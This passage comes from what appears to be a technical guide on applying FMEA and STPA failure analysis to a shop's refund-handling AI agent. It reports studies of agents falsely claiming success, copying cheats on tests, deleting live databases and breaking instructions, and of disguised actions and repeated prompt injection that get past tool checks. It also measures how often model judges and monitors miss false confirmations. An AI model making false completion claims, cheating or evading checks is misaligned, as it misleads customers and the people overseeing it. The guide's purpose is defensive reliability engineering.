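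The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For the shop, with 200 conversations a day, the formula gives:

| Test conversations, all clean | Failure rate still possible | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 28 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 10 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2 |

Sixty clean conversations are compatible with ten failures a day, even though the test feels thorough to the person who has to write and read them. The true rate may be far below this upper bound, or even zero, but sixty trials are too few to show whether it is. A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 8%. The owner needs about 3,000 clean trials, or 15 days' worth of conversations, to support a claim of "below 1 in 1,000".

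These numbers limit which occurrence ratings a small test can justify. On Mercolli and colleagues' scale, sixty conversations without a failure rule out only the top level, above 5%. Justifying the bottom level, below 0.01%, would take about 30,000 conversations without a failure. That is five months of the shop's business, and the vendor may well have changed the model by then.

Judging the trials takes more work than running them, though ordinary code can judge the refunds. The airline test that Rabanser and colleagues used compares the final state of the database with the correct one, and the shop could do the same with a copy of its order records. Invented policies are harder to check because somebody has to read each reply. At a minute each, 3,000 replies take 50 hours. Pan and colleagues add that the result of such a test also depends on who or what judges it, which tasks are sampled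 and how many of them are difficult.

### Similar prompts are not independent trials

The formula assumes that each test conversation is an independent draw from what customers will send. Twenty rewordings of "can I return this jacket?" are far from independent, because all of them depend on whether the context includes the returns policy. The agent will probably get nearly all of them right or most of them wrong. Rewordings do test sensitivity to phrasing, but they provide little evidence of how the agent handles questions about gift cards or damaged parcels.

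The bug-fixing results show how strongly failures cluster by task. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of bugs on a first attempt. Had every bug been equally hard for it, simple multiplication predicts how five attempts at each bug would turn out:

| Outcome of five attempts at a bug | Predicted if all bugs were equally hard | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 88% | 52.9% |
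| Five successes | 0.5% | 15.5% |

The agent solved some bugs nearly every time and others hardly ever. Repeating one test conversation therefore mostly teaches the owner about that conversation.

Statisticians describe this clustering with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between repeats of one task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) applies it to agents, with 64 trials of each question. A standard correction then estimates how many independent trials a clustered test is worth. If the owner runs *n* trials in groups of *m* similar ones:

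$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Six scripts with ten rewordings each make sixty trials. If ρ, the correlation between rewordings of the same script, is 0.5, those trials give about as much information as 11 independent ones, and the ceiling on the failure rate rises from 5% to 24%. This is only a rough guide, because the owner can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures. It does suggest testing sixty different situations before testing sixty phrasings of a few.

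A better approach is to split the rate into two factors. The wrong-order refund can only happen to a customer with more than one order:

$$P(\text{wrong order}) = P(\text{two recent orders}) \times P(\text{wrong order} \mid \text{two recent orders})$$

If 1 conversation in 20 involves a customer with two recent orders, and the agent picks the wrong order in 1 of 5 of those, the overall error rate is 1%, or two wrong refunds a day. Sixty ordinary conversations would include about three such customers, and there is a 55% chance that the test would show no wrong refunds. Sixty conversations that all involve two recent orders would almost certainly expose the problem. If none of them produced a wrong refund and they were reasonably varied, the upper limit on the error rate would be 4.9% for these customers and about 0.25% overall, or about one wrong refund every two days. Getting the same assurance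 from ordinary conversations would take about 1,200 of them.

The shop can count the first factor in its own order records without knowing anything about language models, so only the second needs a test. The method works only for situations the owner has already thought of, so the list of failure modes has to come first.

### Rebuilding incidents with and without the hazard

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, measured the second factor for incidents that really happened. News reports usually blame some feature of the surroundings, such as a test suite that uses the live database. The researchers call this feature the hazard. Their system, ROGUE-AI, builds two offline copies of each incident, which differ only in whether the hazard is present. The copy without it is the matched control. For a model *M*, a hazard *H* and a harm *h*, the effect of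 the hazard is

$$\tau_M = \Pr[h \mid \text{do}(H)] - \Pr[h \mid \text{do}(\neg H)]$$

where "do" means that the experimenters put the hazard in or took it out themselves. The control matters because an agent might cause the same harm without the blamed feature, and a single rebuild could not show this.

Language-model agents collected 253 reports, checked them against primary sources and built 108 replications of 96 incidents. A model from a different vendor reviewed each build. Before the real test, a deliberately reckless script had to cause the harm in the incident copy and fail to cause it in the control. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek then ran three times in each condition. Because agents misreport what they have done, ordinary code checked files, database rows or payments to determine whether harm had occurred.

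One replication is based on a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. In the replication, the agent works under a declared freeze on code changes, and a user reports a broken search function. A project file contains a note that testing and the live site share one database. The tests begin by recreating a table in that database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. The models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions.

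Across all replications, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions and in at most 1% of control sessions. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, the counts were 64 harmful sessions out of 357 with the hazard and 1 out of 549 without it. In 51 of the 108 replications, none of the five models caused any harm. The researchers' headline figure, that ROGUE-AI reproduced 89% of the incidents' harm, includes later rounds in which they used older or weaker models, allowed more turns or restored missing details.

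These percentages are rates given the hazard, and the researchers chose the incidents because something had gone wrong. They don't mean that agents cause harm in a fifth of their work. They correspond to the second factor in the shop's calculation, and the breakdown by cause is useful for the same reason:

| Cause of the incident | Replications | Harm with the hazard, lowest to highest model | Harm in controls |
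|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on the wrong file, account or amount | 10 | 17–21% | 0% |
| Took a major step that nobody had to approve | 19 | 29–44% | 0–3% |
| Broke an explicit instruction | 8 | 0–30% | 0% |
| Stated false facts or policies | 4 | 0–20% | 0% |

The wrong-order refund belongs in the top row because all five models did about equally badly on it. The invented policy belongs in the bottom row because three models caused no harm and the other two caused harm in about a fifth of sessions. However, four replications are too few to rank the models.

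Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained only 2%. An occurrence rating therefore describes the agent and its surroundings together, and removing the hazard usually changes the rating more than switching models does. Switching from the worst of the five models to the best would lower the harm rate from 33% to 18%, whereas removing the hazard lowered it to 1% or less for every model. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, still caused harm in 12% of incident sessions on the 63 replications it completed, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five.

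The choice of model matters a great deal in some cases, though the averages don't show it. In 39 of the 108 replications, some models caused harm and others did not. In the Replit replication, GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records in 60 repeated sessions, although the five models together did so about half the time. An owner who tests a new model on a specific row and sees such a difference can reasonably lower that row's rating, but a vendor's general claim that the new model is more reliable does not justify doing so.

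Wang and colleagues also tested whether telling an agent about the hazard helps. For each model they took 7 to 11 replications in which it had caused harm at least twice in three sessions, and changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Sessions with harm, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Neutral note of the same length after each tool result | 83–98% |
| User's message repeats the rule | 67–80% |
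| Note states the hazard but not its consequence | 58–82% |
| Task names a safe way to do the work | 17–60% |
| Note states the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |

The neutral note barely helped, so the warning's effect came from its content rather than from the extra text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 benefited most from the full warning, with harm in 1 of 40 sessions. The other models improved less, and at least one still caused harm in more than half of its sessions. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions by two of the models, a tool result had shown the hazard before the harmful step, but the agent never mentioned it in its own text. This may explain why spelling out the consequence matters.

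The shop could attach such a warning to the order lookup: "This customer has two recent orders, and refunding the wrong one pays out money we do not owe." The warning is worth adding, but it does not justify cutting an occurrence rating from 5 to 2 unless a test with the shop's own model supports the change. There is better evidence for the action in the owner's worksheet, which is code that blocks the refund until the customer confirms the order number. When a simulated user had to confirm risky actions, the five models caused no harm in 135 sessions, so by the arithmetic above the upper bound on the harm rate is at least 2%. However, the simulated user always paid attention, and a real customer may type "yes" without reading. Confirmation can also stall the work. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with it and 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence.

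### Registries and session logs

The largest collections of agent failures can't supply an occurrence rate, because a rate needs both a count of failures and a count of the occasions on which a failure could have happened. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of publicly disclosed events from 2022 to 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. Nobody knows how many agents were running over those years or how many failures went unreported, so the registry's 92 safety failures without an attacker might come from a million agent sessions or a billion.

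Even percentages within the registry mostly reflect how the records were collected. Among 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved actual harm. Excluding the ten websites that contributed the most records raises the figure to 40%. Across the whole registry, 87 of the 92 safety failures caused harm, compared with 2 of the 199 flaws that researchers had privately reported to vendors. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates, and note that NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation has the same limitation. Registries are still a good source of failure modes for the worksheet.

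In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. They found 16,118 episodes of misalignment, or 0.78 per session, in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or intended. The shop could not use this as an occurrence rate even if it sold software, because a single session can contain many episodes and most of them lead only to wasted effort and lost trust.

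The 11 episodes that caused hard-to-reverse damage look more useful. They occurred in about 1 in 1,900 sessions, which would mean one every nine days at the shop's volume. But the language model that graded severity matched human experts only 64% of the time, and a count as small as 11 depends heavily on such judgements. The developers were also supervising the agents and often stopped them before a mistake spread. The sessions came from people who had chosen to publish their logs, and sessions in the same project were not independent. The next session had an episode 52% of the time after a session with one, compared with 34% after a clean session.

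The greatest obstacle for the shop is that Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if the developer objected. A developer can see that code does not work, but a customer who reads an invented returns rule has no reason to doubt it and will not object. Applied to the shop's transcripts, the same method would miss almost all cases of the invented policy.

The owner's morning reading could provide a better rate than either source if the owner picked transcripts at random instead of opening the ones that look interesting. Reading 20 a day for 15 days would cover 300 conversations involving the shop's real customers, prompt and model. If none contained a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1%, at least for failures that a reader would recognise in a transcript.

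### Attackers who retry and agents that copy

A low frequency is poor protection against someone who can try again. Wang and colleagues rebuilt twelve published attacks that use prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The five models caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions, or about 1%. If an attack has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

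$$1 - 0.99^k$$

which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. Sending the same message again may achieve less than this, because failures cluster and a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again. But an attacker can change the message, and once a version works, can keep using it. The failure rate then jumps from 1% to whatever the attacker likes.

A defence's measured failure rate can understate the risk from someone who tries to get around it. Allowlists, spending caps and similar checks on tools limited harm to 26 of 730 sessions. When the researchers disguised the harmful action to get past the check, harm rose to 98 of 352, though they wrote disguised versions for only some of the replications. The owner should therefore ignore the measured frequency for any row that involves a dishonest customer and ask what stops a second attempt. A code-enforced limit on each customer's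 total monthly refunds works however many times the attacker tries.

Multiplying frequencies also gives the wrong result when agents see each other's work. In Vaid's programming problems, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in a record of their teammates' work, 94% cheated too. Labelling the cheat as rejected helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

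Suppose the owner runs two agents on each refund and pays only if they agree. If each goes wrong 7% of the time independently, both go wrong in 0.5% of cases. If the second agent reads the first one's answer and copies a mistake 94% of the time, both go wrong in 6.6% of cases, so the second agent adds almost no protection. Hiding the first answer helps, but it does not make the two independent. Rabanser and colleagues point out that agents often share training data and tend to fail together. Both agents would also face the same customer with the same two orders.

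A shop with one agent can also have this problem if it feeds past cases back into the context as examples. In one of Vaid's experiments, which used programming problems with a planted cheat, 72 of 84 agents copied a cheat that the record presented as their own earlier attempt. The effect depends on the model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied. Still, one wrongly approved refund in a file of "resolved cases" could turn a rare mistake into a routine one. The owner should check each example before adding it. If a bad example causes several failures, the owner should count them as one fault with many effects and reflect this in the severity rating as well.

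## Detectability ratings and silent failures

The owner can only count failures that somebody notices, so an occurrence rating depends on how well the shop detects them. FMEA has a separate rating for detection, but engineers designed it for products that an inspector checks before they leave the factory.

### Inspection before delivery

NPTEL's *What is Design FMEA?*, a lecture from an Indian engineering course, defines the detectability rating in manufacturing as how likely current checks are to find a fault before the part reaches its next user.

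The car industry is more specific. VDA QMC's *FMEA Alignment AIAG and VDA* (2018), a presentation of the draft handbook, counts only checks made "prior to shipment of the product". A factory gets a 1 if its tools cannot physically produce the faulty part, and a 9 if it inspects a random sample. The shop's owner reads a sample of transcripts, but only after the email has gone out, so the false confirmation strictly gets a 10, as if nobody had checked, rather than the 9 that sampling would suggest. The same rule gives a 10 to the wrong-order refund and the invented policy, which the owner had rated 7 and 8, so every row has the same rating and the scale cannot help to rank them.

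Agents differ from factory parts in two ways that affect detection. A brake disc can wait in a crate until an inspector measures it, but a refund reaches the payment service within seconds of the model generating the call, so there is no time for inspection unless the shop adds a delay. The agent also writes the reports that most people use to judge its work. A crack is visible in the disc itself, but an email confirming a refund looks the same whether the refund succeeded or failed.

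Carmakers faced the timing problem with faults that appear on the road, long after the last factory inspection. The 2019 handbook added a supplementary FMEA for these faults. As Quality Training Portal's *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs* explains, it replaces the detection rating with a monitoring rating and also covers what happens after the car or the driver detects the fault. SAE International included this supplement in its 2021 standard. In the 2018 draft, a fault detected only after the "fault tolerant time interval" scores 10 for monitoring, the same as a fault that nothing can detect. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) quotes ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, which defines that interval as the minimum time between a fault and a possible hazardous event.

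### Two measurements in place of one rating

The monitoring scale suits an agent better, but it is still a judgement from 1 to 10. The shop could measure two quantities instead. The first is the chance that somebody notices a failure and corrects it before it becomes irreversible. If *T* is the time until someone notices, *R* the time needed to put things right and *W* the window in which that is possible, then

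$$p_W = \Pr(T + R \le W)$$

The window for catching a failure depends on the action. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. The shop's refunds are an exception because the payment service allows reversals for 24 hours. The shop can't recall an email that falsely confirms a refund, but it can make the email true by paying the refund before the customer starts to worry. A 24-hour deadline seems reasonable for that too, though the owner has to choose it. Car engineers also currently rely on subjective judgement to decide when a hazardous event begins.

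The second quantity is the time from a fault's first occurrence until a person knows about it. A fault in the prompt or the payment connection repeats, so the number of customers affected is roughly the daily failure rate multiplied by the number of days the fault goes unnoticed. For an act with no window, better detection can improve only this second measurement. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has safety staff and far more money than a shop, so resources alone do not ensure quick detection.

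Suppose the shop's false confirmation happens in 1 conversation in 100, or twice a day. This rate is a guess, and the rate in simulated customer service was higher. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 runs by eight families of models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. About 22% of the airline and retail runs failed, and in nearly half of these failures, or about one run in ten overall, the agent told the customer that the job was done. The test tasks are probably harder than most of the shop's conversations, and vendors have since released newer models.

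If the owner reads 10 of the day's 200 transcripts at random, each false confirmation has a 5% chance of being among them. The chance of having read at least one then grows slowly:

| Days of reading | False confirmations so far | Chance of having read one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10% |
| 7 | 14 | 51% |
| 14 | 28 | 76% |
| 30 | 60 | 95% |

After a week, 14 customers are waiting for money and the owner has about an even chance of knowing that anything is wrong. If the failure were ten times rarer, reaching an even chance would take more than two months. These figures are a best case because they assume that the owner recognises the failure. The conversation looks successful unless the transcript includes the payment service's error message and the owner looks at it.

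A nightly comparison works much better. A short program collects the day's emails that mention a refund, looks up each one in the payment service's own ledger and lists those without a matching payment. If it runs at midnight and the owner reads the list at eight, the only cases past the 24-hour deadline are those from between midnight and eight the previous morning, when few customers write. The chance of detection in time is therefore close to 100%. The program will miss emails whose wording it does not recognise, but the owner can catch some of these cases by also listing every refund call that returned an error and did not later succeed.

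The same ledger exposes the double refund, since two payments for one order stand out (the owner can dismiss the occasional pair of legitimate partial refunds). It does nothing for the wrong-order refund, where the email and the ledger agree on the wrong order. Each problem needs its own record:

| Problem | When correction stops helping | Record to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-order refund | 24 hours after payment | Order number the customer confirmed |
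| Invented policy | When the customer acts on it | Written returns policy |
| False confirmation | When the customer starts to worry; say 24 hours | Payment ledger |
| Double refund | 24 hours after payment | Payment ledger |

The invented policy is the hardest of the four to detect. A program can compare amounts and order numbers, but it takes a person or another model to decide whether a reply contradicts a written policy.

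### Eight weeks of one operator's silent failures

The arithmetic above uses an invented shop. Detailed records from real small operators are rare, but Wu (2026) provides one in *When Errors Become Narratives*, which describes a personal-assistant system that the author runs on a single Mac. The system has about 40 scheduled jobs, uses eight language-model providers and sends its results to one user through WhatsApp and Discord. Claude, working as a coding agent, helped build and maintain it.

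Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 silent failures, in which every automatic check passes while the system is failing. They stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour, and these kept passing through most of the incidents. A person reading the system's output noticed about 70% of the failures, from clues such as a digest that seemed shallow or a message that had not arrived.

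In four of the incidents, the language model turned an error into plausible text, a kind of failure that older software does not produce. In one, a nightly job used a model to extract themes from about 290 notes and then combine them. A malformed character cut a request short, and the server returned an error. A logging function wrote the error to the same output that the program read as results, so error messages were cached in place of themes. Asked to find connections among these messages, the model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models, and the system delivered it to the user as a routine digest. The most important repair was to send log messages to a separate channel, which required changing only a few characters.

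The shop's false confirmation works in a similar way. The payment error appears only in the context of the agent, which then writes a fluent but misleading email.

The failure that went unnoticed for 60 days was in a backup to an external disk. The operating system was refusing access to the disk, and it also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty results that looked normal. The shop's ledger comparison could fail in the same way. If the payment service rejects the program's password and the download comes back empty, a carelessly written comparison will find no double refunds for as long as the problem lasts. The comparison's report should therefore include how many payments and emails were compared, so that a reader can notice when either count is zero.

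These records come from one system with one operator. Wu and Claude classified the incidents themselves, with no independent check, and Claude also drafted the paper. A larger limitation is that the count included only failures that had been silent and were later fully investigated, so a fault that a test caught at once could never appear in it. The tests' poor results follow largely from that rule, as the paper acknowledges. Failures that were still silent in June are also missing, so the longest actual silence may exceed 60 days. The 70% is an estimate, and may reflect an unusually attentive operator who set aside half an hour a week to read the output as a user would.

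Reading worked much better there than it does in the shop because the operator was also the user and received nearly everything the system produced, and many of the faults spoiled a whole digest or stopped it arriving. The shop's owner sees one conversation in twenty, and the fault affects one in a hundred. Reading is a good way to discover a problem that nobody had thought of, especially one that affects many conversations, but for a known, rare failure the owner needs a check that covers every case.

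### Asking the agent

The agent's own report is the easiest detector to use, but it is nearly useless for catching the false confirmation because the false report is the failure. The problem is common enough that vendors now track it. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on "false completion claims", and OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among its misaligned behaviours in coding. Inaccurate self-reports made up 23% of the misalignment episodes in the 20,574 coding sessions described earlier.

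A model that reasons at length before it answers is not necessarily safer. In Advani's data, the reasoning model Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely claimed success in 79% of its failures, the highest rate of any model. In its reasoning text, it tended to explain why the action should have worked without checking whether it had. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 13%. The choice of model therefore matters, but even with the best one, the shop would still have some failures reported as successes.

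In simulated telecom support, where the customer could also check the state of the device or account, false claims made up only 3% of failures. Advani treats the link between customer checks and fewer false claims as a hypothesis, since it rests on one type of task and 15 cases, but a shop can easily give customers something to check, such as a refund notice sent by the payment service. If the agent emails a customer to say a refund was issued and no notice arrives, the customer has a reason to write back.

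### A second model as judge

Many firms have a second model read an agent's transcripts. Advani tested five models as judges, with several prompts, on a sample of about 300 runs. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best combination of judge and prompt scored 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help. They treated confident closing language as a sign of completion, which false confirmations also contain. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a current model might do better.

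A simple classifier that weighs words and pairs of words scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. The paper also reports that flagging 10% of runs finds 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the published recall and precision imply that false successes were about 7% of the runs used for the classifier's figure but about 45% of those used for the judge's. When 45% of runs are bad, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of them can find only 22% of the bad ones. The classifier still scores clearly higher on AUROC, which does not depend on the share of false successes.

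The shop probably does not need the classifier either. In a new type of business, the classifier works much less well until it has 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind. At two false confirmations a day, collecting 50 takes at least 25 days. To label them, the shop would have to compare confirmations with the ledger, which already identifies the false ones without a classifier.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in the runs of a scripted support desk and found a much better judge. A fairly small model, told to check each step, flagged every fault of four types that left the final reply unchanged, and none of 100 clean runs. Advani also tried a step-by-step prompt, but it scored 0.59 at best. The most likely reason for the gap is that a fault planted in one step of a scripted run leaves a clear discrepancy, while real failures are messier and their evidence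 may be spread over several steps. An owner whose judge gets a perfect score on scripted test cases should expect it to do worse on real conversations.

Even a judge that describes a problem correctly may have no effect. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared the built-in judge of their company's ordering agent for food and drink brands with a thorough human review of simulated conversations. The automatic gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch and none of 23 confirmed defects in a later batch of 100 conversations.

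The judge's written notes explain much of this. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or the order confirmation, and 113 of them came with a failing score for "brand voice" because the scoring form had no suitable category. The scores had no effect on the gate, which responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, because nobody had connected it to the judge. Connecting it would not have solved everything, since a small team cannot follow up notes on 57% of conversations, and the study does not establish how many of the notes were correct.

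In the same study, the ordering agent's judge did better on faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, than on those that required comparing several turns. This suggests that a judge is better suited to catching the shop's invented returns rule than the false confirmation. The judge can spot the invented rule in a single reply if it has the real policy, but to spot the false confirmation it must compare the email with an earlier error message.

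How much a judge adds depends on what it reads. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) finds that it adds most when it reads evidence that the first model did not use, and that using a different model helps only if the two make different errors. The paper expresses the remaining risk as a product:

$$\Pr(\text{wrong and accepted}) = \Pr(\text{wrong}) \times \Pr(\text{accepted} \mid \text{wrong})$$

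With an error rate of 1 in 100 and a judge that accepts half of the errors, one false confirmation a day still gets through. The share of errors that the judge accepts has to be measured on this agent's own errors. A judge that agrees with people about 95% of ordinary conversations may still accept nearly every false confirmation, because most ordinary conversations contain no error.

### Human approval

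Approval before the act is the only detector here that leaves all the available time to correct an error, since no money has moved. It suits the wrong-order refund but cannot catch the false confirmation, because the owner approves a correct refund and the call fails afterwards.

The difficulty is approval fatigue, the term Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses for the loss of attention that Microsoft's red team exploited. Anthropic had an outside vendor measure this with 1,053 paid testers in a coding exercise (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

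Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check to replace these requests, and reports that the check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and an owner approving payments from the shop's account would probably look harder. But reading ten transcripts a day also gives the owner a 5% chance of seeing a bad case, so approving a long run of refunds could take far more of the owner's time and catch no more of the errors.

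Users of the same company's coding agent accept 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The two rates are not strictly comparable, since plans may simply need more correction, but it is plausible that people engage more with rarer questions that give them something to assess. The shop could therefore ask for approval only when a customer has two recent orders. By the earlier estimate, that is 1 conversation in 20, or at most ten requests a day, and each request can show both orders beside the customer's message.

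### An independent record

Comparison with a record that the agent did not write is the strongest of the four detectors when such a record exists. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared programmed checks with a model judge on 120 completed computer tasks that people had also graded. The programs inspected the state of the applications and matched the human verdict on 113 tasks. The judge used screenshots and the agent's reasoning and matched it on 95. The researchers had to write a program for each task, which would be a heavy burden for a general assistant, but a shop whose agent moves money in only one way needs just one program.

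A check can easily lose its independence by relying on records the agent wrote. If the agent notes each refund in the customer's file, its emails will match the file even when a refund failed, because both repeat the same error. Only the payment service's ledger shows whether money moved. For the invented policy, the comparison should use the policy document that the owner maintains, not a summary that the agent stored.

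### Defects that drown out errors

Detectors can also fail because something more basic is broken. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tested a set of monitors on an unfinished system for checking audit documents. They generated paperwork for 120 fictional companies and ran the system 220 times. In 100 runs, the documents contained one planted error, such as a wrong total or an impossible date. The other 120 runs had no planted errors and included a counterpart to every faulty run.

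The monitors could not distinguish runs whose documents contained an error from runs whose documents did not. The system treated every document as an invoice, and the component meant to compare documents never received any and reported "pass" every time. One monitor raised about 46 alerts in every run because of the invoice problem, with or without an error in the documents. A few alerts about a wrong total would not have stood out among these, and the system never got far enough to produce them.

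Boston and colleagues then sorted the 10,453 alerts using severity levels adapted from FMEA and a US military standard. The 10,210 "marginal" alerts went to automatic tracking and the 243 "critical" ones went to a person, whose list was 43 times shorter as a result. But 220 of the 243 critical alerts arose because the test setup counted hidden Mac files as missing documents. Severity also depended only on which monitor had raised the alert, and none of the alerts identified a planted error. The experiment therefore shows that severity levels can shorten a list of alerts, but not that the shorter list contains the important errors.

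Sorting alerts by severity is still sensible for the shop. An alert about a payment that matches no order should reach the owner's phone at once, while a clumsy reply can wait for the weekly reading. The audit system's defects suggest that, before sorting alerts, the owner should open a few complete contexts and confirm that they contain the policy, the order list and the tool results. If a broken link keeps the returns policy out of the agent's context, every answer about returns is suspect, and a monitor that looks for unusual answers has no normal ones to compare them with.

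### Planting the fault

If a detector has never raised an alert, the system may be healthy or the detector may be broken. Wu found 67 checks that had passed every time for months while running empty code, because the program looked for their instructions in the wrong field. Wu found them when a deliberately planted violation failed to trigger a new check. Wu now plants a violation to test every new check and reverses it afterwards.

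The shop can do the same for the false confirmation in an afternoon, using a copy of the agent's setup and the payment service's test mode, so that no customer receives anything:

1. Make the refund call fail, and write the false email by hand. Waiting for the agent to produce one could take days.
2. Prepare a clean twin of each case, with the same conversation and a refund that succeeds.
3. Run the detector on both, exactly as it runs on an ordinary night.
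4. Record whether an alert appears, when a person reads it and when that person has put the refund right.

The clean twins guard against a detector that simply flags a lot. Mohammadi gave one judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and it appeared to catch between 34% and 76% of the faults, depending on the type. But these faults did not change the reply, so the judge had received exactly the same text as in the clean runs and must have been flagging those just as often. The useful figure is the difference:

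$$\Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{fault}) - \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{clean twin})$$

A judge that flags 14 of 20 planted cases and 12 of their 20 twins is hardly worth paying for, because the two rates differ by only 10 percentage points. If the ledger comparison flags all 20 planted cases and none of the twins, its miss rate could still be as high as 14% by the formula from the previous section, assuming the cases are varied enough to count as independent. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge flagged none of 100 clean runs, but its false-alarm rate could still be 3.6%, or seven false alarms a day at the shop.

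The planted emails should vary in wording, and some should sound very confident. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, roughly 20 to 25% of the verdicts changed for both the classifiers and the judges. Even a varied set contains only failures the owner could imagine, so the weekly reading is still necessary.

Recording when a person acts matters as much as recording the alert. In one of Wu's incidents, the component that handled all messages was down for nine hours despite having three alarms. A quiet-hours filter suppressed one, another wrote a warning to a log without notifying anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking. Each alarm might have passed a test on its own. Planting a fault on a Saturday night without warning anyone tests the whole path from the error to the person who fixes it. Such a test would also have shown the makers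 of the ordering agent that their judge's scores prompted no action.

The test result can replace the detectability rating in the worksheet. For the false confirmation, the entry might change from 9 to "20 of 20 planted cases found, 0 of 20 twins flagged, refund corrected within 10 hours". The new entry would include the test date, because a later edit to the prompt or change at the payment service can break the comparison without any visible sign.

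## Control analysis with STPA

Planted faults and FMEA worksheets cover only failures that somebody has thought of, and the double refund is easy to miss. STPA starts from the losses and works back to the commands that could cause them. The refund command is enough to illustrate its four steps.

### Losses and hazards

The first step produces a short list of losses. For the shop it might be:

- L-1: The shop pays out money it does not owe.
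- L-2: A customer goes without money the shop owes, or relies on something false that the shop told them.
- L-3: A customer's personal details reach somebody else.

The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to each loss:

- H-1: The shop has refunded more than it owes on an order (L-1).
- H-2: The shop owes a customer a refund and nobody is dealing with it (L-2).
- H-3: A customer has a false statement from the shop about money or rules (L-2).
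- H-4: An email contains another customer's details (L-3).

The lists don't depend on the agent and would be the same if a person answered the emails, so they stay valid when the vendor changes the model.

Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, a condition the system must meet. For H-1, the constraint is that the shop must never refund more than it owes on an order. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to coding agents inside a large AI company and adds an "if-then" constraint for when the first constraint is broken. The shop's version would be that if it refunds too much, somebody must notice and reverse the payment within 24 hours.

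### The control structure

In the second step the analyst maps the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. Engineers usually draw a diagram, but a table works for a system this small:

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | Language model | New versions, changes to serving software | Nothing about whether a refund was right |
| Owner | Agent | Prompt, returns policy, tools, $500 limit, switching off | Some transcripts, nightly ledger comparison |
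| Owner | Payment service | Reverse a refund within 24 hours | Payment ledger |
| Agent | Payment service, through the shop's payment code | Issue refund | Success, an error or no reply |
| Agent | What the customer is told | Send email | Customer's replies |

A customer can ask for a refund but has no authority to order one, so the customer is not a controller here. In most engineered systems, requests and orders arrive by separate routes, but an agent receives the owner's prompt and the customer's email as text in the same context, and only the language model distinguishes between them.

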